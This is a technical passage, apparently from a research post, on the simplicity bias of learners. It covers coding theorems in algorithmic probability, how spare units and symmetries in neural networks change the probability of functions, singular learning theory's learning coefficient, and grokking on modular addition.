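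The difficulty disappears for functions on a fixed, finite set of inputs. The procedure can run each program on every input and, once it has stopped on all of them, compare the complete table of outputs. The coding theorem therefore covers behaviour on a given training set, or on a training set and a test set together. It does not cover functional equivalence when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

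Lang also separates the probability of what a learner observes from the probability of the hypothesis behind it. Suppose one hypothesis predicts 0 forever, another predicts 1 forever, and under a third, a fair coin toss decides between these two sequences. A prior of 1/3 on each gives exactly the same predictions as a prior of 1/2 on each of the first two and nothing on the third. The choice between these priors matters only to someone who asks which hypothesis is true.

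Counting implementations of hypotheses is also more sensitive to the choice of machine. Lang credits Cole Wyeth with an argument that changing the universal machine can alter these probabilities by more than any constant factor. For example, a machine might require the description of each hypothesis to be written twice. Descriptions of 20 and 50 bits then become 40 and 100 bits, so the odds between them rise from 2³⁰ to 2⁶⁰. The machine is still universal, and its probabilities for observed sequences still agree with the original machine's up to a constant factor. One reason is that a single hypothesis can describe the original machine, which then runs everything else at the old length.

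### Sequences without an end

Solomonoff's method predicts sequences that may continue forever, and in this setting the gap between the two measures is not bounded by a constant. The machine writes its output one bit at a time and never erases a bit. The probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Péter Gács proved that the coding theorem does not hold for these definitions, contrary to Levin's conjecture, as Schmidhuber (2000) recounts in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*.

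The proof fails at step 4. Different finite outputs come from different programs, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. But an output that begins with 000 also begins with 00 and with 0, so the same programs contribute to all three probabilities. The probabilities of the strings of each length can add up to 1, so the total over the first thousand lengths can be 1,000, and there aren't enough codewords of the required lengths. Handling each length separately avoids this, but the decoder then needs the length, which adds at most about the complexity of that number. A typical length around a million takes some 20 bits to specify, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

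For most practical purposes, the gap therefore grows slowly if at all. Gács showed that for infinitely many strings it exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function, which tends to infinity but stays below 10 for any length that could be written down in the physical universe. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) improved this lower bound. In the discussion of Soares's post, one of the readers who had cited the constant bound corrected himself after noticing that Soares was thinking of infinite sequences. For strings of ordinary length, though, the constant in the theorem for finite strings could easily be larger than the growing term.

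### Programs with a time limit

The decoder in the proof is too slow to use in practice. To recover x in the example above, it may have to run a large share of all programs of up to 130 bits, and there are more than 10³⁹ bit strings of that length alone. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that the proof relies on unlimited time and that it is unclear how to adapt it to limited time. Since no real learner can run every program, the practical question is whether a string that a fast random process often produces must have a short program that is also fast.

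Complexity theorists call a random process that outputs strings a sampler. Examples include running a random program for a limited number of steps, and drawing random weights for a network and writing down its labels for a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a sampler produces the n-bit string x with probability δ. Levin's measure Kt(x) takes running time into account. It is the smallest value of program length plus log₂ of running time among programs that output x, so doubling the running time adds as much to the total as making the program one bit longer.

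Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, showed that a good coding theorem still holds under certain hardness assumptions. In the form that later work uses, Kt(x) is at most log₂(1/δ) plus a term proportional to log n. Roughly, the assumption is that some problems that take exponential time cannot be solved in much less than exponential memory. If so, a fast program can generate bits from a short seed to replace the sampler's random bits. Most complexity theorists consider such assumptions plausible, though no one has proved them.

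In *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022) prove a bound that needs no assumption, because they allow the program to toss coins as long as it prints x with probability at least 2/3. The length of such a program plus log₂ of its running time is at most about 2 log₂(1/δ), again plus a small term. Their method also finds the program quickly.

Because of the factor of 2, the new bound helps only when redundancy is high. In the example with 2³⁰ programs of 130 bits, δ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound is at least 200 bits, which is worse than the 130-bit programs already available. For 2ᵏ programs of n + k bits, the bound is an improvement only if k is greater than n, meaning that each program has more arbitrary bits than essential ones. Under a strong assumption about cryptography, Lu and colleagues show that no efficient method of finding the programs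 can do better than a factor of 2, though shorter programs may still exist.

The factor disappears if the program can use a long random string whose length isn't counted. Lu and colleagues prove that for at least two thirds of these random strings, some fast program of about log₂(1/δ) bits prints x. But each random string may need a different program, so this does not give a single short implementation. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, note that this way of measuring program length is essentially −log₂ of the time-limited algorithmic probability. The measure is therefore close to Soares's measure with a time limit, which is why its coding theorem is so tight.

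Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2026), in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds*, consider a sampler that outputs one particular n-bit string x almost every time. The sampler is itself a short randomised program for x. But showing that the deterministic complexity Kt(x) is even slightly below n for infinitely many lengths would settle a major open problem, because it is equivalent to proving that some problem solvable in exponential time has no efficient randomised algorithm.

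Cryptography gives a reason to expect a large gap in some cases. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let f be a one-way function that gives different outputs for different inputs, and let a sampler choose x at random and print x together with y = f(x). Given y, only one x is possible, so its conditional probability δ is 1 and log₂(1/δ) is 0. If a coding theorem held here, a fast program of a few times log n bits would produce x from y. We could then reverse f by trying every program of that length, since there are few of them. Hirahara and colleagues prove that an average-case conditional coding theorem, for programs that may toss coins, holds if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If secure cryptography is possible, a time-limited learner can therefore face outcomes that are certain given the data it has seen, but that no short, fast program can produce from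 that data.

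## A wide network with spare and interchangeable units

A wide neural network can contain spare units that act much like the ignored bits after a program's END marker. We can count them in a small network with 10 inputs, a single layer of 100 hidden units, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its 10 incoming weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function, such as ReLU. The network then multiplies each hidden unit's result by that unit's outgoing weight and adds the 100 products to get the output. It has no biases, the constants that many networks add to these sums.

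The network therefore has 1,000 incoming weights and 100 outgoing ones. Let each weight be −2, −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. One weight then takes two bits to specify, so a complete setting of all 1,100 weights takes 2,200 bits.

### Switching off the spare units

Suppose a function needs only two hidden units. A network with just those two could compute it with 22 weights, or 44 bits. In the wide network, two units must have those same 22 weights, and the other 98 can each have an outgoing weight of 0, which fixes 120 weights in total. The spare units' 980 incoming weights can take any values, because the network multiplies those units' outputs by 0. A random setting meets these conditions with probability 4⁻¹²⁰, or 2⁻²⁴⁰, so the function takes 240 bits, measured as −log₂ of its probability. Buzaglo and colleagues use this argument for networks with one hidden layer.

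Any two of the 100 units can compute the function, in either order. That gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 placements and lowers the function's description length to about 227 bits. A few other weight settings also work. For example, two spare units with identical incoming weights cancel if their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Counting such pairs raises the function's probability by only about 1%.

A function that needs 100 distinct units leaves none spare, so all 1,100 weights have to take particular values. The units can still go in any of about 2⁵²⁵ orders. If these are its only implementations, the function takes about 1,675 bits to specify and is more than 2¹⁴⁴⁸ times less likely than the two-unit function. In general, a function that needs k units takes 2(10k + 100) − log₂(100!/(100 − k)!) bits.

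| Units needed | Bits in the smallest network | Weights fixed in the wide network | Cost before counting placements | Cost after counting placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 120 | 240 | 227 |
| 10 | 220 | 200 | 400 | 334 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 600 | 1,200 | 889 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 1,675 |

Spare units matter more than reorderings here. Their free weights reduce the number of bits needed to specify the two-unit function by 1,960, while reordering reduces the number needed for the 100-unit function by only 525. The raw parameter count is wrong for both functions. Counting every weight in the wide network gives 2,200 bits for each. Counting only the weights in the smallest sufficient network gives 44 bits for the two-unit function, which is too low because it omits the bits needed to switch off the spare units, and 2,200 bits for the 100-unit function, which is too high.

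Each extra spare unit adds bits to a function's total because its outgoing weight has to be 0, whereas an extra bit after END adds none. In a network of 1,000 units, the two functions take about 2,020 and 3,011 bits. The gap between them shrinks from 1,448 bits to 991 because a wider network has more places to put each working unit, though a working unit still fixes 10 incoming weights that a spare unit leaves free.

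The two-unit functions are also very rare as a group. There are fewer than 2⁴⁴ of them, so a random draw produces one with probability below 2⁻¹⁸². On average a quarter of the outgoing weights are 0, and a typical draw has about 75 working units. Nearly all random networks are therefore complex, even though a simple function can be far more likely than any particular complex one. The preference for simple functions appears only after data have ruled out most of the alternatives.

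### How many examples are enough

The formula that gave the number of training examples for END strings, (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε, also applies to networks under guess and check. Here p is the probability that a random setting computes the same function as the "teacher", the network that generates the labels. Buzaglo and colleagues prove the formula for p below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, with training examples that are independent draws from one distribution. The proof treats the random settings as a list that someone wrote down before seeing the data:

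1. A network equivalent to the teacher probably appears among the first few multiples of 1/p draws. It fits any training set, so guess and check stops there at the latest.
2. The network it returns therefore comes from a list of roughly 1/p candidates, chosen without regard to the data.
3. A candidate with an error rate of ε or more fits N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is below e^(−εN).
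4. Multiplying this by the length of the list limits the chance that any bad candidate fits. The chance is small once N exceeds ln(1/p)/ε by a modest margin.

Learning the two-unit function with an error rate below 10% and 95% confidence requires 1,683 examples, while learning the 100-unit function requires 11,723. The standard guarantee, which covers every setting that fits, requires 15,280 examples for either. Someone who knew in advance that two units were enough could train a two-unit network, for which the standard guarantee requires only 335 examples. The wide network thus adapts only partly to the simple function.

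With more data, bad solutions become extremely rare. A corollary by Buzaglo and colleagues implies that after 5,000 examples from the two-unit function, networks with an error rate of 10% or more make up less than one part in 10²⁴ of the settings that fit, except on an equally small fraction of training sets. A training method that usually found bad solutions would have to be strongly biased toward this tiny set. The error rate here is measured on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, so two functions can differ on inputs that never occur in that distribution without affecting it.

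### Deeper networks and scaling parameters

In a deeper network, a spare unit has connections to every unit in the next layer, which makes it more expensive to switch off. Let the wide network have layers of width d₁, d₂ and so on, let d₀ be the number of inputs, and mark the widths of a narrow teacher of the same depth with a star. Each weight or bias takes one of Q values, including 0, and the activation function returns 0 when its input is 0. Buzaglo and colleagues show that a random setting of the wide network matches the teacher with probability at least Q⁻ᴹ, where M is the number of values they fix:

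- In a plain network, M is the sum over all layers of d\*ₗdₗ₋₁ + d\*ₗ.
- In a network with scaling parameters, M is the sum over all layers of d\*ₗd\*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ, taking d\*₀ to be d₀.

A scaling parameter multiplies a unit's weighted sum before the bias is added. If the scale and the bias are both 0, the unit produces 0 for every input. Its incoming and outgoing weights then have no effect, so two zeros switch off the whole unit. Without scaling, every connection from a spare unit to a working unit in the next layer needs its own zero.

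The difference can be large. A plain network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has 1,103,001 weights and biases. If a teacher with 20 units in each hidden layer can produce the labels, the first formula fixes 23,041 of those weights and biases. Most of these are the 19,600 weights set to zero between the 980 spare units in the first hidden layer and the 20 working units in the second. With scaling, the total falls to 6,422, not far above the teacher's 2,461 weights and biases.

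Scaling doesn't help the network with one layer of 100 units, because each spare unit has only one outgoing weight, and setting that weight to zero already switches the unit off. With biases included, the formulas give 123 fixed values for the plain network and 224 for the scaled one.

All these results assume that a narrow teacher exists, which restricts the possible functions. A function of 10 inputs that passes through only two units depends on just two weighted sums of the inputs, so changing the inputs in the other eight independent directions has no effect on its output. For real images, nobody knows how narrow a teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how narrow it would have to be for their theorem to account for a 30% error rate with ResNet-18, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With two-bit weights, a teacher with an eighth as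 many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters, would have to be able to produce the labels.

The count also relies on each weight having only a few possible values. When weights are continuous, a random draw never copies the teacher exactly, so Buzaglo and colleagues count settings that are close enough to give the same labels on the training set. This requires a margin. No training input may lie within some angle α of the boundary where one of the teacher's units switches, and the final output needs a margin too. Each incoming weight of a working unit then takes about −log₂(sin α) bits, or 5.8 bits for an angle of one degree, compared with two bits in the example above. For random Gaussian inputs, the margins were close to the limits of numerical precision, and the continuous result was no better than the discrete one.

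Finally, the theorems cover guess and check but not gradient descent.

### Reordering, sign flips and rescaling

Reordering the hidden units is a symmetry, meaning a change to the weights that doesn't change the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many others. The activation function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights has no effect on the function. A layer of 100 tanh units therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent sign patterns. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so each unit has a continuous family of equivalent settings.

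Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have larger symmetries. Each attention head compares positions in a text using two weight matrices, one for "queries" and one for "keys", and only their product affects the result. We can therefore multiply the first by any invertible matrix without changing the result if we change the second to cancel the effect. In a head of width 64, this allows the weights to vary in 64² = 4,096 independent directions. The head's other two matrices allow another 4,096.

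Symmetries like these tend to favour functions that use more units, whereas spare units favour functions that use fewer. If the allowed weights are symmetric around zero, sign flips multiply the number of implementations by 2¹⁰⁰ for a function that needs 100 tanh units, but only by 4 for a function that needs two. Flipping the signs of spare units adds nothing to the count, because those signs were already free.

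### When there are other equivalents

A list of symmetries gives only a minimum number of implementations unless someone proves the list complete. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, two irreducible networks of the same size compute the same function only if exchanging units and flipping signs turns one into the other. A network is reducible if a network with fewer units could compute the same function, which happens in three cases: a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, a unit's incoming weights are all zero, or two units have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exactly opposite.

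Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, notes that Sussmann's result covers almost all settings of continuous weights. But the exceptions, reducible networks, are the important cases for simple functions. Every implementation of the two-unit function in the wide network is reducible, because 98 of the network's units are unnecessary.

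Reducible networks also allow units to trade places gradually. Suppose units A and B are working and C is spare:

1. Change C's incoming weights until they match A's. This has no effect while C's outgoing weight is 0.
2. Transfer A's outgoing weight to C little by little, keeping the total constant. C has now taken over A's job, and A is spare.
3. Use the same two steps to give B's job to A, which leaves B spare.
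4. Use them again to give C's job to B.

A and B have swapped roles, C is spare again, and the function stayed the same throughout. According to Zhao and colleagues, Şimşek and others proved in 2021 that one extra unit per layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies of a minimal tanh network in this way. With continuous weights, the 9,900 placements of the two-unit function therefore belong to one connected set of solutions.

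ReLU networks can have further equivalents even when no unit is spare. For any two inputs x and y,

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y).

Each side is a network of three units, and no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. For example, when x = 1 and y = 2, the left side is 1 + 2 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 0 + 3. The identity requires each side's incoming weights to add up to exactly zero, so it almost never arises with random continuous weights but is more likely when weights have only a few possible values. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) classifies all the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

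For deeper ReLU networks, the main theorems show that some region of the weight space has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved a version of this for networks whose layers never get wider from one to the next. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved it for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended it to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide.

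The region need not be large. Grigsby and colleagues describe several ways in which additional, "hidden" symmetries arise:

- A unit may never switch on. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit in the second hidden layer with only negative weights and a negative bias stays off for every input, and small changes to its weights have no effect. With five incoming weights and a bias, random signs produce this in one unit out of 64.
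- Two connected units may never be on together, in which case the weight between them has no effect.
- A later unit may output zero wherever some earlier weights make a difference, and so erase their effect.
- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat subspace. One can then tilt the boundary of a unit in the next layer without changing its response to any input that reaches it.

To see how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks of each of several designs and estimated how many independent ways small weight changes could alter each network's function. A network that reaches the theoretical maximum probably has no hidden symmetries. With four layers, 25%, 48% and 66% of networks reached it when the input and the layers were 5, 10 and 15 units wide. With six layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. The share fell slightly when the input stayed at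 5 and only the hidden layers became wider. Most of the deeper networks therefore had hidden symmetries, at least at these small sizes.

Even a network with no unnecessary units can have equivalent weight settings that reordering and rescaling its units don't produce. Grillo and Montúfar construct a whole region of deep ReLU networks in which no unit can be removed, but the weights can still change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives networks in which the function computed by each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, up to reordering and rescaling, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine all of its weights in this way.

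The list of known symmetries in practical networks is still growing. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) built an automated search that found new ones, including some in pretrained transformers. Some of the symmetries it looks for preserve outputs only on a particular batch of data, so they connect networks that are equivalent in training but may differ on other inputs. For large networks, a count based on known symmetries is therefore a lower limit on the number of implementations, and the uncounted implementations may not be spread evenly across functions.

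### A corrected parameter count

One way to correct a parameter count for this redundancy is to count the independent ways that small changes to the weights can alter the function. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) calls this number the functional dimension, and subtracts it from the number of weights to measure redundancy at a given setting of the weights.

If the 100-unit network has ReLU units and continuous weights, then at a typical setting each unit has one direction of change, rescaling, that leaves the network's function the same. The functional dimension is therefore 1,100 − 100 = 1,000. Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for the designs their theorem covers, the largest functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

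At a setting that implements the two-unit function, the functional dimension is only 118. Each of the two working units contributes 10, its 11 weights less one for rescaling. Each of the 98 spare units contributes 1, because a small change to its outgoing weight would switch it on. The other 982 of the 1,100 directions have no effect. The same architecture has 1,000 effective parameters in one part of its weight space and 118 in another, so no single parameter count can describe it. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that settings with a low functional dimension correspond to simpler functions, which this example fits.

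Functional dimension counts directions, but it doesn't measure how far one can move along each or how likely that movement is under the prior. Turning it into a probability requires choosing a prior.

### How the choice of weights and coordinates changes the count

Even with discrete weights, the set of allowed values matters a great deal. If the units are tanh and the allowed values are −3, −1, 1 and 3 rather than −2, −1, 0 and 1, a weight still has four equally likely values, but none of them is 0, so no single weight can switch a unit off. The 98 spare units have to cancel in pairs. The second unit of each pair copies the first, but with the sign of its outgoing weight reversed (or, equivalently for tanh, the signs of all its incoming weights). This fixes 11 weights per pair, compared with two when a zero could switch off each unit.

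If we count all the ways to pair the units and flip their signs, the two-unit function now takes about 804 bits and the 100-unit function about 1,575. The simpler function is still far more likely, but the gap has fallen from 1,448 bits to 771, even though the network's size and number of settings haven't changed.

With continuous weights, the choice of prior can determine which function is more likely. Suppose a ReLU unit has a single input x, a positive incoming weight w and a positive outgoing weight a. For positive x it computes awx, so the function depends only on the slope aw. Rescaling moves the weights along a curve of constant slope. One prior makes a and w uniform between 0 and 1. Another writes them as e⁻ˢ and e⁻ᵗ and makes s and t uniform between 0 and 5. The table gives the probability under each prior that the slope is close to 0.1 and the probability that it is close to 0.5.

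| Prior | Slope 0.1 ± 0.01 | Slope 0.5 ± 0.01 | Slope 0.5 ± 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and w uniform | 4.6% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| s and t uniform | 1.9% | 0.11% | 0.56% |

With a tolerance of 0.01 for both slopes, the first prior makes 0.1 about 3.3 times as likely as 0.5, and the second makes it about 17 times as likely. With a tolerance of 10% of the slope, which means comparing the first and last columns, the first prior favours 0.5, while the second still favours 0.1. "More volume" therefore has no definite meaning here without both a prior over the weights and a way of deciding when two functions are close.

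A change of coordinates alone does not alter these probabilities. If w is uniform between 0 and 1 and we describe it by t = −ln w, the same prior has density e⁻ᵗ, and every range of slopes keeps its probability. The probabilities change only if we choose a prior that is uniform in the new coordinates instead. However, the setting with the highest density can depend on the coordinates. Here all values of w have equal density, but the density over t is highest at t = 0, which corresponds to w = 1.

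Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, show that in any model, a suitable choice of coordinates can give any setting of the weights the highest posterior density. An alternative is to look for the most probable function. To convert a density over weights into a density over functions, they divide it by √det(JᵀJ), where J lists how much each output changes when each weight changes. The result no longer depends on the weights' coordinates, but it does depend on how one measures the distance between functions, including which inputs count and by how much.

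Redundancy also causes a problem for this method. If moving in some direction in weight space doesn't change the output, as with the incoming weights of a spare unit, the determinant is zero and the density becomes infinite. Qiu and colleagues find that neural networks have such trivial solutions, and their practical method uses an approximation that avoids them. Adding up the probability of all the weights that implement a function, or come within a stated tolerance of it, avoids these infinities but still requires a choice of prior and tolerance.

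## The volume of weights around a solution, with modular arithmetic as the test

With continuous weights, the odds between two functions depend on the tolerance, which is how closely a setting of the weights must match a function to count as implementing it. Singular learning theory measures how fast the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero, so it doesn't have to choose one tolerance.

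Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. The loss here is an average over the distribution that the examples come from, not over one training set. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the formula for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

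The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m, the multiplicity, determines how many logarithmic factors there are, and c is a constant. When λ is lower, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases, so a larger volume of nearly optimal weights remains at a small tolerance.

### Three losses with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the lowest possible loss is 0.

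- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc of radius √ε. It takes up πε/4 of the square, so λ is 1.
- If the loss is w₁² and the model never uses w₂, the acceptable weights form a strip that takes up √ε of the square, so λ is 1/2.
- If the loss is w₁²w₂², it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The acceptable weights form a cross with a thick centre, which takes up √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) of the square. Here λ is again 1/2, but m is 2.

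| Loss | Share of the square at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1/2 | 2 |

In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, each of which matters, λ is d/2, so we can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to pick out an acceptable setting of the weights.

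A smooth change of coordinates doesn't alter λ, and neither does a change of prior, as long as the prior density near the solution is positive and finite. The two priors that gave such different odds for the slopes 0.1 and 0.5 change only the constant c, and λ is 1/2 for both slopes under either prior.

### The free energy formula

Bayes' rule penalises a setting of the weights by a factor of e for every 1/n of extra average loss, where n is the number of examples. With n examples, the settings that keep most of their weight are therefore those within about 1/n of the best loss. The total weight of a region is roughly e^(−nL) times V(1/n), where L is the loss at its best point. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the region's free energy:

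F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded.

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. When there are few examples, a region with a higher loss can be more probable if its coefficient is lower. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 higher than region B but a coefficient lower by 10. If we ignore the smaller terms, A is more probable until 0.001n exceeds 10 ln n, at about 117,000 examples, and B is more probable after that.

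If the losses are equal, the region with the smaller coefficient is favoured. With coefficients of 10 and 12, the odds in favour of the first region are about n² to one, ignoring a constant factor. This is a million to one at 1,000 examples and 10¹² to one at a million examples.

Each region contains many slightly different functions. More examples eliminate the less accurate ones, and the region with the higher coefficient loses volume faster. The odds between regions can therefore change, which is consistent with the earlier result that exact data cannot change the odds between two functions that both fit.

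An older rule, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalizes complexity by (d/2) log n. Rao proves in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* that this overstates the penalty by (d/2 − λ) log n in certain linear models. The BIC counts every parameter in the model, including those that a particular solution leaves free.

### Unused parameters and symmetric copies

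An unused parameter lowers λ by 1/2 compared with one that the data pin down, which saves ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits at a million examples. If a solution has a finite number k of separate symmetric copies, its total volume is k times as large at every tolerance. This adds log₂ k bits to its advantage, regardless of the number of examples. Reordering 100 distinct units, for example, adds about 525 bits.

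| Unused parameters | Saving at 1,000 examples | Saving at a million examples | Examples needed to save 525 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 bits | 10 bits | about 10³¹⁶ |
| 10 | 50 bits | 100 bits | about 4 × 10³¹ |
| 53 | 264 bits | 528 bits | about 900,000 |
| 100 | 498 bits | 997 bits | about 1,450 |

With enough data, even one unused parameter outweighs any fixed number of copies, but with realistic amounts of data, the copies matter more if the two solutions differ by only a few unused parameters. In the wide network with 100 ReLU units, they differ by hundreds. The functional dimensions counted earlier, 118 for the two-unit function and 1,000 for the 100-unit one, correspond to coefficients of at most 59 and about 500. At a million examples, this difference of at least 441 amounts to about 8,800 bits, far more than the 525 bits from reordering.

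Continuous symmetries such as rescaling lower λ because they let the weights move along a direction without changing the function the network computes. If every solution has the same symmetries, they lower λ by the same amount for each, and the effect cancels when solutions are compared.

These figures leave out the bounded term, which can be large, for example when a parameter has a very small effect. Suppose the loss is w₁² + 10⁻⁸w₂². Strictly, λ is 1, because both weights affect the loss. But at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, w₂ can take any value between −1 and 1, so the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/2. w₂ starts to affect the volume only when the tolerance falls below 10⁻⁸, which takes about 100 million examples.

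### Two solutions to modular addition

Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 53, the sum of 50 and 10 is 7. There are 53² = 2,809 pairs of inputs, so researchers can train a network on some and test it on the rest. The network often reaches perfect accuracy on the training pairs while doing poorly on the others. After much more training, it learns to add nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement called grokking. Modular addition makes a good test because the memorising solution and the generalising solution both fit the training data.

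Cullen and colleagues propose that the network moves from a region with a higher coefficient to one with a lower coefficient. They study networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit squares its weighted sum. Two blocks of p inputs represent the two numbers, where p is the modulus, and p outputs represent the possible answers. With K hidden units, they derive these coefficients:

- For a memorising solution, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. This assumes that the incoming weights of the hidden units stay close to their random starting values and only the output weights learn.
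- For a generalising solution that uses all the hidden units in a generic way, λ is K(3p − 1)/2.

Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. With these values, the formulas give a coefficient between 2,783 and 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one, which is the opposite of the order the theory predicts. The comparison is uneven because the first formula treats the hidden layer as fixed and the second counts both layers. Cullen and colleagues also allow for a solution with fewer effective units, each of which adds 79 to the coefficient. By that formula, the generalising solution falls below the top of the memorising range only if it uses at most 343 of the 1,024 units, and below the bottom only if it uses at most 35. They warn that trained networks may have lower coefficients than the generic formula gives. The evidence for a lower coefficient after grokking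 therefore comes from measurement rather than from these formulas.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with 162,816 weights. The usual estimator starts from the trained weights and takes many small training steps with added random noise, while a restoring force keeps the weights close to where they started. It records how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means many nearby settings are almost as good, so the estimated coefficient is low.

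Averaged over 100 runs from different random starting points, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed. Accuracy on the training pairs hardly changed meanwhile, so the estimate reflected a change that training accuracy did not, even though it uses only the training data. A simpler measure, the average curvature of the loss, behaved similarly until the network had generalised. Then the curvature rose, while the estimate kept falling until it levelled off.

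These runs also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and could itself push a network away from memorising. The fall in the coefficient is therefore consistent with a preference for volume but doesn't show that volume caused the switch.

The final coefficient also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalised. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is not simply a small solution with spare units added. But spare units can also raise the coefficient, because keeping them switched off constrains their weights. In this design, holding a unit's 53 outgoing weights near zero adds at most 26.5 to the coefficient, while a generic working unit adds 79. The slope of the relationship between coefficient and width would therefore distinguish the two cases better than its linearity does.

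### Does the coefficient predict the switch?

The free energy formula describes what happens as the number of examples, n, grows. In grokking, the training set stays fixed while the number of training steps grows, so log n never changes. The formula can predict which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not when gradient descent will reach it. Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction and attribute the timing to the dynamics of training.

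Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy could predict the time between memorising and generalising. Lakkapragada hypothesised that the logarithm of this time varies linearly with the change in free energy, by analogy with the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, which relates the rate of a reaction to its activation energy.

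Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs for p = 53, or about 1,124 examples. Of the 500 networks, 168 grokked. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the coefficient before and after the switch and calculated the change in free energy. The fitted line had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as consistent with the hypothesis, but it explained little of the variation in timing.

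The direction of the slope is also hard to interpret. The paper defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one and reports that it is negative, which would mean free energy rose during grokking. A second test, on 60 very small networks that go through several abrupt changes, gave an upward slope with one method of detecting the changes and a downward slope with another. Lakkapragada calls the overall evidence mixed.

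The Arrhenius equation gives a reason to expect a weak relationship. In it, the speed of a transition between two states depends on the height of the barrier between them, not on the difference between their energies. A ball in a high valley can stay there for a long time if the ridge beside it is tall, however deep the next valley is. Lakkapragada lists a way of estimating such barriers as future work.

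Lakkapragada also tested the estimator on linear networks whose coefficients are known exactly. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of r units, the coefficient is 100r − r²/2. The fitted curve had the right shape, but its two terms were 13% and 14% too small. In a separate trial on a wave-fitting problem, a wide network meant to memorise had a lower coefficient than a simple model built from waves and meant to generalise. The two models had different architectures, so the trial did not compare them under one prior. Still, the result is a reason not to use the coefficient to compare the complexity of solutions across architectures.

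### Matching a function on every input

The learning coefficient depends on the distribution of the training examples. If every training maze has a green door in the right-hand wall, a small change to the weights that affects only mazes with the door on the left doesn't change the loss. The coefficient therefore measures the redundancy of solutions that are equivalent in training but may behave differently on other inputs.

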